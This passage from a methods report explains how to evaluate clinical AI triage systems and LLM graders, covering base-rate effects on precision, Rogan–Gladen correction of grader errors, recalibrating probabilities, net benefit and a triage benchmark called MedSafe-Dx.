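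Another objection is that nobody talks to a chatbot like this. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply from other researchers, notes that the prompt required the system to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state a numerical confidence. It also describes evidence from open-weight models that internal features related to medicine are active while the model reads the patient's story but inactive when it picks a letter. If ChatGPT Health works in a similar way, the forced choice may hide knowledge that it would use in an ordinary answer. The reviewers of the original study raised the related points that real patients write long, disorganized messages and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to open an app.

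Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that the app is free, available at all hours and doesn't turn away urgent cases, and that OpenAI included emergency referrals in HealthBench. They now call the study a stress test. They also argue that 51.6% is probably a lower bound because their vignettes were complete and clear, and a system that fails on those is unlikely to do better with a patient's muddled account.

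That last argument is their weakest. Clean information makes the task easier, but a ban on questions makes it harder, and so does a set of emergencies dominated by a condition the system handles badly. Together these could raise or lower the measured failure rate, so 51.6% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the rate in real emergencies.

The forced-choice format is a stronger objection to the measured failure rate than to the finding that the system underestimates some emergencies. If the textbook emergencies used the same format, it can't be the whole explanation, because the system got most of those right. Something about the asthma cases made it underestimate the danger, and a patient with asthma who is close to respiratory failure may well describe their symptoms to a chatbot before calling anyone. The failure is worth fixing whether it happens in 5% of such conversations or 50%.

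To determine how much the format matters, researchers would need to retell the same emergencies in patients' own words, let the system ask questions, and have physicians judge where its advice would send the patient. They would need many more than four cases, with several for each condition. Estimating the failure rate in actual use requires real conversations, which Ramaswamy and colleagues could not access. OpenAI can, and it could draw a random sample of those its monitors mark as possible emergencies, plus a smaller sample of the rest.

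## Checking the reference labels and the automated grader

In all of these tests, someone has to decide whether each answer was safe. Review by doctors is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade each answer against written criteria. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used such an automated grader. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three.

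The precision of a grader that flags unsafe answers depends on how common those answers are. Suppose it flags 90% of unsafe answers and passes 95% of safe ones.

| | Enriched set, 50% unsafe | Natural sample, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Safe answers flagged | 25 of 500 | 495 of 9,900 |
| "Unsafe" verdicts that are correct | 95% | 15% |
| Share of all answers flagged | 47.5% | 5.85% |

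The grader looks trustworthy on the enriched set, where the share of answers it flags as unsafe is close to the true 50%. On the natural sample, it flags almost six times the true share. The flagged share equals the true share only when there are as many false alarms as misses, which for this grader happens when a third of the answers are unsafe.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations (5.6%) over six months. A second model rechecked every flag and could not confirm 94% of them. If the second model was right, the true failure rate among all evaluations was closer to 0.3%, plus any failures the graders missed.

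Enrichment can also make a bad grader look good. A grader with 95% recall and 40% specificity agrees with the correct labels 46% of the time when a tenth of the answers are unsafe, and 84% of the time when four fifths are. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety graders, reports a possible example. PolyGuard, a grader that flags far too many answers, agreed better with the reference labels in several categories when the prompts were adversarial, and the paper suggests this may be because more of the answers were unsafe.

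### Correcting the observed rate

The earlier formula for estimating a base rate from a system's flags also corrects for a grader's errors. If the grader has recall $R$ and specificity $S$ and flags a share $q$ of the answers, the true unsafe rate is

$$b = \frac{q + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the example, it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%. At such a low rate, a small error in specificity can cause an error larger than the estimate itself.

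| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 93% | −1.4% |
| 94% | −0.2% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.2% |
| 97% | 3.3% |

Recall hardly matters here. Using 80% instead of 90% changes the corrected rate from 1.0% to 1.1%.

The variance has one term for each of the three estimates. With $n$ graded answers, and $n_0$ safe and $n_1$ unsafe answers that people have labeled to check the grader, it is

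$$\text{Var}(b) \approx \frac{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-b)^2 S(1-S)}{n_0} + \frac{b^2 R(1-R)}{n_1}}{(R+S-1)^2}$$

With 10,000 graded answers, 200 labeled safe answers and 200 labeled unsafe answers, the estimated unsafe rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. The 95% interval runs from below zero to 4.6%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the unsafe rate is negligible or several percent.

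Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is large, at 3.7 points, because the estimate of specificity comes from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence would be 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and negative if two had.

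Labeling many more safe answers narrows the interval, but slowly. Measuring a 1% unsafe rate to within half a point takes about 9,900 labeled safe answers, even with an unlimited number of graded answers. Doctors reading a random sample would need to label only about 1,500 answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general condition for a corrected grader to beat human labels alone, given the same labeling budget. If recall and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% even in the best case, when half the answers are unsafe. At a 1% unsafe rate, both must be above 99%. For rare failures, a grader is more useful for choosing which answers people should read than for estimating the rate.

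The correction still works with an enriched labeled set because it uses only the grader's recall and specificity. The labeled answers can have any mix of safe and unsafe, as long as the grader's recall and specificity are the same on the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues show that other popular corrections depend on the mix. Prediction-powered inference, for example, measures how far the flagged share is from the true share on the labeled set and adds that difference to the observed rate. On the enriched set the flagged share was 2.5 points too low, so this method would change 5.85% to 8.35%, further from the true 1%.

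A grader may behave differently on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a grader mark answers to biology exam questions. Its Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus one), which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. On these questions, reusing one calibration for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by J, or by the equivalent balanced accuracy, because accuracy and F1 change with the mix of answers. If a grader has the same error rates on two models, the difference between the shares of answers it flags for each model is the true difference multiplied by J.

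### Three review sets for one grader

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) studied whether a prompt can stop language models from giving overconfident clinical answers when important information is missing. Four models each answered 300 questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a cautious one. The cautious prompt told them to list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient.

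The main grader, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-nano, marked 49.3% of the standard answers unsafe and 24.7% of the cautious ones. When Claude Sonnet 5 regraded the same answers, the reduction in the unsafe rate was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. Of 3,534 answers both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone marked 1,147 unsafe and Sonnet alone marked 15.

To find out which grader was right, three doctors rated samples of the answers without seeing the model, the prompt or either grader's verdict.

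| Review set | How Afrasyab chose the answers | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Balanced across models and prompts | 120 | Doctors called 6.7% unsafe, the grader 44% |
| Adjudication | Extra answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged | 90 | Doctors called all 46 disputed answers they could judge safe |
| Enriched | By type of input and prompt, ignoring the graders | 72 | Doctors called 6 of 66 judgeable answers unsafe, and the grader had flagged all 6 |

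The first two sets show that GPT-5.4-nano flags too many answers, but they provide little evidence about the unsafe answers it misses. The validation set held only about eight unsafe answers, and the adjudication set concentrated on answers the grader had flagged, which can't be misses. Afrasyab therefore built the third set from questions with missing information, answered under the standard prompt, the cautious prompt or a prompt that told the model to commit to a definite answer.

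This choice did not depend on the grader's verdict, and a hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a grader flags 60 of them and 90 of the safe ones. Its true recall is 60%.

| Answers chosen for review | Unsafe and flagged | Unsafe and missed | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 flagged answers | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 75 flagged and 75 unflagged | 30 | about 3.5 | 89% |
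| 150 answers to prompts that produce 40% unsafe answers | 36 | 24 | 60% |

Choosing answers by the grader's verdict makes the unsafe answers it flagged more likely to be selected than the ones it missed. Choosing by prompt avoids this, provided the grader spots unsafe answers equally well across those prompts.

That proviso is the main weakness of the third set. Of the eight answers that at least one doctor called unsafe, seven came from the prompt that forced the model to commit. These are probably blatant cases, and the grader may do worse on subtler ones. It caught seven of the eight, and all six that a majority of the doctors called unsafe (interval 61% to 100%). Its specificity was 55% (42% to 67%), and its precision was 18% to 21%, depending on whether an answer counted as unsafe by majority or by any doctor's vote. Afrasyab concludes that the grader rarely misses an unsafe answer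 but raises about four false alarms for each real one, and that its rates are not absolute measurements. The claim about false alarms is much better supported than the claim that the grader rarely misses an unsafe answer, which depends on six to eight answers.

The 55% specificity can't be applied to the main experiment either. A grader that wrongly flags 45% of safe answers would flag at least 45% of any set, but this one flagged only 24.7% of the cautious answers. With 55% specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives those answers an impossible unsafe rate of −37%. The grader's specificity on them must be at least 75%, so part of the measured improvement may come from fewer false alarms on cautiously worded answers.

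The improvement is also probably much smaller than 24.7 points. About 15% of the grader's flags in the validation set were correct. If that holds for the standard prompt and the grader misses nothing, only about 7% of the standard answers were unsafe. The 15% comes from about 53 flags, so the true share could be as high as 27%, which would make the unsafe rate about 13%.

Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of the adjudication set. This doctor had called 5.8% of the validation set unsafe but called 87.8% of the adjudication set unsafe, with nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers. The doctor marked none of the answers as cut off, whereas the other two marked 17 and 19. Excluding a reviewer after seeing the ratings is risky, particularly since these ratings would have supported the grader. But the reasons for the exclusion are convincing, and the other two doctors agreed on 97.1%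 of the answers they could judge, so they would have outvoted the third almost every time. Afrasyab also documented the reason and kept the excluded sheet with the study's data.

### Labeling only the flagged cases

Reviewers with little time tend to read only what the system flagged, which leaves recall unknown. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, had an expert panel review 1,000 outputs linked to the system's red alerts. The panel rated 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but these ratings can't show how often the system failed to raise a red alert when it should have. Begg and Greenes' correction can help only if someone also checks some of the unflagged cases.

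MagicSchool's results show that a count of confirmed flags can understate the number of failures. On 2,482 invented test cases, the original graders raised 4,002 flags, of which reviewers confirmed 24. After Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote the criteria, changed some of the grading models and often required several runs to agree, the graders raised 88 flags, of which reviewers confirmed 43. At least 19 of the 43 were not among the original 24. Either the original graders missed them or the first audit, which relied partly on fixed rules, wrongly dismissed them. Both versions could have missed other failures.

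Requiring agreement between runs also lowers recall. If the runs were independent, requiring three unanimous runs would cut the example grader's false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.01%, but its recall would fall from 90% to 73%. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues tested their graders on 570 invented severe failures, and the final graders caught them all. They don't present this as an estimate of recall, and it would be a poor one, because the team deployed graders for the most serious failures only if they caught every case. Some graders were also tested on only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a recall as low as 73.5% even on severe failures.

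Pooling the flags of several systems finds more failures but still misses any that no system flagged. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared how people and language models choose papers for a literature review, and notes that a paper missed by every workflow that fed the final check is left out of the recall calculation.

Planting errors avoids this, because the evaluator already knows where they are. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A set of fixed rules combined with a majority vote of language models caught 97%. Agents also skipped the check in unaltered runs. Among 587 such runs that the benchmark's grader had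 accepted, the rules flagged nine in which the agent was right to order nothing but had never looked up the result that justified this.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Doctors also mislabel answers, and an enriched set can hide how much those errors affect measured recall. Suppose reviewers recognize every unsafe answer but wrongly label 1% of safe answers unsafe. A natural sample of 10,000 with 100 truly unsafe answers then has 99 mislabeled ones. The example grader flags 90 of the truly unsafe answers and about 5 of the mislabeled ones, so its measured recall is 48% instead of 90%. In the enriched set of 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers, the same reviewers would mislabel only five, and measured recall would be 89%.

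Rechecking the labels helps, but rechecking only the answers where the grader and the doctors disagree inflates the grader's score, because every corrected label turns a disagreement into an agreement. The recheck should also include a random sample of the agreements.

Some questions have no clear right answer. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician made independent errors at the same rate on safe and unsafe responses, about 15% of one clinician's labels would be wrong, and even a perfect grader would agree with that clinician only about 85% of the time. The majority label from three clinicians would be wrong about 6% of the time.

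Reviewers also need to work without seeing the grader's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a language model's suggested labels adopted many of them. The model then scored much higher against their labels than against those of people who had worked alone. The clinician in the NHS medication study had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) also acknowledges this problem with its labeling form, which displayed the grader's verdict.

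### A procedure for checking a grader

1. Write down what counts as unsafe, and have at least two clinicians, preferably three, label each answer independently. They should not see the grader's verdict, the model's name or the prompt condition. Let them mark an answer as impossible to judge, and report how many they marked.
2. Find extra unsafe answers using something independent of the grader, such as the type of question, the prompt or a planted fault. Choose the rule before looking at any verdicts, and include subtle failures as well as blatant ones.
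3. Add a random sample of ordinary answers to measure specificity. If failures are rare, this sample needs to be in the thousands, but the doctors' labels on it also give a direct estimate of the unsafe rate.
4. Calculate recall and specificity separately for each model, prompt and type of failure. Use one calibration for several models only if the grader's accuracy on them is similar.
5. Report the counts and intervals for both measures, then the observed rate and the corrected one. If the corrected rate is negative, the specificity is too uncertain or comes from the wrong kind of answers, and rounding the rate up to zero would hide that.
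6. Repeat the check whenever the grader changes. After a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's graders, the share of answers passing its test for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the cause was the grader.

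## Turning corrected scores into clinical consequences

An evaluator has to convert rates, such as a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, into counts to show a hospital how many patients its software will miss next year and how often it will interrupt a doctor. Among $n$ patients, the software finds $nbR$, misses $nb(1-R)$ and falsely flags $n(1-b)F$, the same counts used in the precision formula. *Understanding test accuracy research* proposes a diagram that presents test results for a group of 1,000 patients. It suggests a larger group for rare conditions, because readers struggle with very small numbers.

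The table shows the clinical consequences for the emergency-department software from the earlier sections, at its base rate of 1% and 60,000 visits a year. The cautious threshold is an invented alternative with 95% recall and a 6% false-positive rate.

| | Per 1,000 visits, standard threshold | Per 1,000 visits, cautious threshold | Per year, standard threshold | Per year, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
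| Emergencies found | 9 | 9.5 | 540 | 570 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Patients falsely flagged | 20 | 59 | 1,188 | 3,564 |
| Alerts per emergency found | 3.2 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 7.3 |

Staff may still notice an emergency that the system misses, so 60 misses a year are 60 possible late diagnoses, not 60 deaths. A falsely flagged patient may go through extra tests and worry. The standard threshold produces about five alerts a day and the cautious one about eleven. If a senior doctor spends ten minutes on each, the alerts take 288 hours a year at the standard threshold and 689 at the cautious one. The cautious threshold finds 30 more emergencies a year but raises 2,376 more false alarms, or 79 for each extra emergency. On a balanced test set of 1,000 visits, the same change finds 25 more emergencies with only 20 more false alarms.

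People who make decisions about tests seem to understand counts better than rates. One participant in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* admitted to always muddling sensitivity and specificity, but understood at once that, at a prevalence of 8%, a test would miss two patients in 100 and lead to unnecessary treatment for 17. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, attributes such mistakes to confusion about which patients each percentage refers to. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* cites research in which clinicians overestimated what a positive result means, especially when the disease was less likely to begin with.

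The counts for misses and false alarms should stay separate, because a combined count can favour software that misses every critical case. *Beyond accuracy* describes the "number needed to misdiagnose", the number of patients tested for each error of either kind, so a higher number means fewer errors. It is 48 at the standard threshold and 17 at the cautious one, but 100 for software that never raises an alert.

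### Adjusting a predicted probability

Many systems give each patient a probability instead of a yes or no, and that probability carries the base rate of the data the system learned from. To move it to a new base rate, the evaluator multiplies its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{b_{\text{new}}/(1-b_{\text{new}})}{b_{\text{old}}/(1-b_{\text{old}})}$$

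A predicted risk of 70% has odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. If the system was trained on data with a 50% base rate, the base-rate odds in training were 1. At a 1% base rate they are 1 to 99, so the patient's odds are divided by 99. This gives odds of 0.0236, or a risk of about 2.3%.

| Probability learned at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
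| 70% | 21% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 32% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 92% | 84% | 50% |

The old base rate in the formula is that of the data used for training or, if the system has since been recalibrated, for the last recalibration. Enriching the test set doesn't change the system's probabilities, but it can make accurate ones look wrong. Suppose a system is correctly calibrated for a clinic with a 1% base rate. Of the clinic patients it gives a risk of 8.3%, one in twelve is sick. On a balanced test set, nine in ten patients with that score are sick, so the system appears to underestimate risk badly. An evaluator who recalibrated it on the test set would make its probabilities wrong for the clinic.

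As Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, the formula assumes that the findings among sick patients, and those among healthy patients, are the same in both places, so that only the proportions of sick and healthy differ. They think this is reasonable for diagnosis, where the disease causes the findings. It is less reasonable for forecasts such as survival, where the findings come before the outcome. The spectrum effect can break the assumption in diagnosis too.

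The original probabilities must also be well calibrated. In public intensive-care records, Flores and colleagues found that a standard mortality score ranked risk more accurately among African American patients than among white patients, as measured by AUROC, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients. They consider the sample too small to generalize from, but the result illustrates that good ranking doesn't make a probability safe to adjust.

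### Moving the threshold as well

After adjusting the probabilities, the evaluator has to reconsider the threshold. Suppose the developer trained the emergency software on a balanced set, and its scores follow two bell curves two standard deviations apart, like the radiologist's level of suspicion in the earlier example. At a 1% base rate, three possible thresholds give very different results.

| Rule for raising an alert | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 visits | Emergencies found, out of 10 |
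|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability above 50% | 84% | 16% | 165 | 8.4 |
| Adjusted probability above 5% | 57% | 3.4% | 39 | 5.7 |
| Adjusted probability above 50% | 10% | 0.05% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

An original probability of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 1%, so the rule in the top row flags everyone at above-average risk. The rule in the bottom row, which adjusts the probabilities but keeps the 50% threshold, misses nine in ten emergencies. The middle row suits a hospital that wants an alert whenever the actual risk is above 5%. The evaluator could get the same alerts by keeping the original probabilities and raising the threshold to 84%, which corresponds to an actual risk of 5%.

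A threshold carried over from another base rate can also distort comparisons between models. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares prediction models on diabetes data in which 21% of the training cases and 49.5% of the test cases were positive. At the usual 50% cut-off, a model that used prior knowledge from a language model had a better F1 than the baseline. The advantage disappeared when each model got its own threshold, chosen on the training data. By the odds formula, an actual risk of 50% among the test cases corresponds to a score of only about 22% from a model trained at the lower base rate. A model that gave everyone higher probabilities was therefore better suited to the 50% cut-off without being any better at distinguishing positive from negative cases.

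Scores from language models used without task-specific training are harder to correct, because nobody knows what base rate their probabilities assume. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a substitute for this missing base rate on five non-medical datasets. They used the model's average prediction on a development set as its implied base rate, then estimated the new base rate from unlabeled cases. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options, this reduced the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where the error was largest. The effect was not significant on the other three. Recalibrating on labeled cases worked much better. An evaluator with a labeled enriched set and its sampling weights can do this by calculating the weighted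 share of patients at each predicted probability who are actually sick.

### A correction that released the wrong patients

A correct adjustment can still cause harm if nobody checks what happens to the patients it moves across a threshold. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that predict whether people with lung cancer will die within two years. The models were trained on one public dataset and applied to another, in which 28 of 123 patients (22.8%) died within two years.

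Conformal triage gives each patient the set of outcomes that the system can't rule out at a chosen error rate, here 10%. If the only outcome left is survival, the system releases the patient without human review. A person reviews all other patients. Li and colleagues split the 123 patients at random 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the probabilities for the new death rate, 31 to set the conformal threshold and 61 to see who was released. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, as in the formula above.

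| Model using clinical data | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to human review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Patients whose outcome was in the predicted set | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Patients who died, released without review | 0% | 39.0% |

The correction more than halves the review work and keeps the error rate at its target, but per 1,000 such patients, about 89 who would die within two years would be released without review. This can happen because the target covers all patients together, and most of them survived. If the system may be wrong about 10 of every 100 patients, and 22.8 of the 100 will die, all ten errors can fall on the dying patients, leaving only 56% of them protected. At a death rate of 10% or less, the target would allow the system to be wrong about every patient who dies.

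Setting a separate threshold for the patients who died reduced the share of them who were released to 1.7%, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review. At a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine deaths to set such a threshold, and a random sample of 31 patients includes about seven. With fewer than nine deaths, the method can't rule out death for any patient, so it releases nobody.

The numbers come from one small group, and the 39% varied widely between splits. The model predicts death, and Flores and colleagues doubt the adjustment's assumption for forecasts of this kind. A second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the dying patients with or without the correction. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often corrections cause harm, but it shows that a correction can cause harm while overall error and workload look fine. An evaluator who changes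 a threshold should recount the positive patients who would go unflagged.

### Net benefit

Whether the hospital should prefer the standard threshold or the cautious one depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, showed how to work this out by asking a doctor or patient at what risk they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At exactly 20%, having the biopsy and skipping it are equally good to him. A one-in-five chance of finding a cancer balances a four-in-five chance of an unnecessary biopsy, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

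In general, acting at a risk of $t$ means that a false alarm counts for $t/(1-t)$ of a true case. Net benefit subtracts the false alarms at that rate:

$$\text{net benefit} = bR - (1-b)F\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* expresses net benefit in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence, which makes it easy to use with an enriched set. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability $t$, alongside two policies that need no software, flagging everyone and flagging no one. At a fixed base rate, net benefit ranks systems in the same order as the expected cost that Godau and colleagues recommend, provided both use the same ratio of harms.

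If the hospital's doctors would check a patient whose risk of an emergency is 5%, they accept up to 19 false alarms for each emergency found.

| Policy | Net benefit per 1,000 visits, 50% base rate | Net benefit per 1,000 visits, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold | 449 | 8.0 |
| Cautious threshold | 473 | 6.4 |
| Flag everyone | 474 | −42 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 8.0 means the software is as useful as finding eight emergencies in every 1,000 visits with no false alarms. At the balanced test set's mix of cases, the best policy would be to flag everyone without using the software. At the real base rate, flagging everyone is by far the worst policy, and the standard threshold is better than the cautious one. The cautious threshold becomes the better choice only if the doctors would accept more than 79 false alarms to find one more emergency.

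Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a system beats flagging no one exactly when its precision is higher than the risk at which the doctors would act. It beats flagging everyone exactly when the share of sick patients among those it leaves unflagged is below that risk. On the balanced set, the cautious threshold leaves 495 patients unflagged, and 25 of them are emergencies. That is 5.05%, just above the doctors' 5%, so flagging everyone is slightly better than using the system at this threshold.

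Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the procedure for a case-control sample. The evaluator takes the base rate from an outside source, usually published research, adjusts every predicted probability to it, and flags patients whose adjusted probability is above $t$. Recall and the false-positive rate are then calculated from the sample and entered into the net benefit formula with the outside base rate. If the base rate is uncertain, the evaluator repeats the calculation over a plausible range. When selection depended on more than the outcome, as in the nested case-control studies that Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues examined, the true and false positives also need sampling weights.

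The highest possible net benefit is the base rate, which only a perfect system reaches. The 8.0 in the table is therefore out of a possible 10, and it can't be meaningfully compared with a figure from a clinic with a different base rate. When the base rate is uncertain, Flores and colleagues average net benefit over a range of plausible base rates, weighting them evenly on the log-odds scale. For a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half of the weight falls on each side of one in 1,000.

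Evaluators often avoid weighing harms by choosing the threshold that maximizes recall plus specificity. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that this is equivalent to acting when the risk reaches the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, this choice implicitly treats one miss as equal to 99 false alarms.

### MedSafe-Dx

Cortico's benchmark *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) assigns penalties to errors directly. It tests whether a language model escalates the patients who need prompt attention and leaves the others to routine care. Each model reads a family doctor's intake summary with the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, but no vital signs or test results. It lists up to five diagnoses and may flag one as concerning. The patients are synthetic and come from DDXPlus, a public dataset covering 49 conditions.

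Twenty models answered the same 900 cases, of which 640 were serious and 260 benign. Of the serious cases, 500 had a dangerous condition (25 patients for each of 20 conditions). The other 140 became serious because of a rule about the patient's symptoms or circumstances, such as black stools, which can mean internal bleeding. A model loses 7 points for a miss and 1 point for escalating a benign patient or escalating a serious patient for the wrong danger. Serious and benign cases each count for half of the total, because Cortico chose the number of each and those numbers aren't evidence of how common such cases are in a real clinic.

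A score of 100 means no errors, and a score of 0 is what escalating every patient as a possible heart attack would earn. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 73.5, but its lead over each of the next four models could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, missed half of the seriously ill patients and scored −116.6.

Cortico audited the labels before this version. Earlier versions gave every patient with a condition the same severity, and the clinicians who advise Cortico noticed that many answers marked wrong looked reasonable. Cortico compared the labels of 150 cases with a reference based on medical literature. The reference was conclusive for 142 cases. Of these, 37 had the wrong label, 25 of them because of the single severity per condition. For example, a patient on a blood thinner with anaemia and black stools had the benign label of ordinary anaemia. The old scoring had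 counted 156 misses across seven models, but only 89 were misses according to the reference. For GPT-5.6 Terra, only one of nine was. Wrong labels distort the scores of good models most, because these models make few real errors, so false ones are a larger share of their total.

Cortico then wrote rules for labelling cases from each patient's symptoms, froze them and tested them on 250 new cases. The rules failed three of the criteria set in advance, so Cortico removed the group of cases that caused most of the problems and drew another 250. On the second set, the rules' labels matched the reference in 196 of 203 cases, and Cortico dropped one rule that had performed poorly. Of the misses, 84% matched the reference and the rest were still in dispute.

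Much of this improvement came from excluding cases where the summary didn't give enough information to determine the right answer. The final rules exclude 24% of the adult patients in the DDXPlus test data. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on excluded cases were unsafe by the reference standard, compared with 14.8% on the others. The benchmark therefore leaves out patients with whom models have more trouble, and its miss rates are probably lower than they would be in a real doctor's surgery.

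The benchmark also has conflicts of interest. Van Oyen, who is Cortico's chief executive and helped write the benchmark, discloses in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (2026) that Cortico's own intake software does this kind of triage and that its chat assistant for clinicians runs on GPT-5.6 Terra, which came seventh. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the reference answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to draft the rules, so three of the top four models helped to define the right answers. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* marks all three with an asterisk, and clinicians are still checking the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such role, and its score of 68.5 was close enough to theirs to suggest that any advantage was modest, but the published data aren't enough to measure it.

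### The order of two models at a lower base rate

Patients with serious conditions make up 71% of the MedSafe-Dx cases. They are also overrepresented in DDXPlus, where Cortico puts the rates of serious conditions at 4 to 16 times those published for primary care. The models' published error rates can be used to recalculate the results for a clinic, assumed here to have 5% serious cases. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and escalated 27.7% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model run without its reasoning mode, missed 15.0% and escalated 16.9%.

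| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 73.5 | 19.9 |
| Precision at the test mix (71% serious) | 90% | 93% |
| Precision at 5% serious | 16% | 21% |
| Serious patients missed per 1,000, at 5% | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Benign patients escalated per 1,000, at 5% | 263 | 161 |

In this benchmark, escalating a patient means ordering a test that the surgery can't do, making a same-day referral or using an urgent pathway. A doctor who saw 30 patients a day and followed Opus's recommendations would escalate about nine of them, but only one or two would need it.

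The next table applies Cortico's penalty points to 1,000 patients at different base rates. It includes the points for escalating a serious patient because of the wrong danger.

| Share of serious patients | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Never escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the published score | 231 | 698 | 1,889 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 268 | 275 | 433 | 700 |
| 5% | 272 | 222 | 251 | 350 |
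| 1% | 276 | 180 | 106 | 70 |

Haiku has a lower penalty than Opus when fewer than roughly 10% of patients are serious (9.4% with the points for the wrong danger and 10.5% without). The rules class 57% of adult DDXPlus patients as serious. Dividing that share by 16 and by 4 gives a crude range for primary care of 4% to 14%, which includes both thresholds.

This does not make Haiku the safer model. At 5%, it unnecessarily escalates about 102 fewer benign patients per 1,000 patients than Opus but misses between six and seven more serious ones, so a clinic should still prefer Opus if it would accept more than 16 needless escalations to avoid one miss. The misses also differ in kind, though each loses 7 points. All 12 of Opus's were patients with sarcoidosis or cluster headache whose cases were classed as serious because of a symptom rule, and it missed none of the 500 whose condition was dangerous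 in itself. Haiku missed 20 of the 25 patients with epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the airway.

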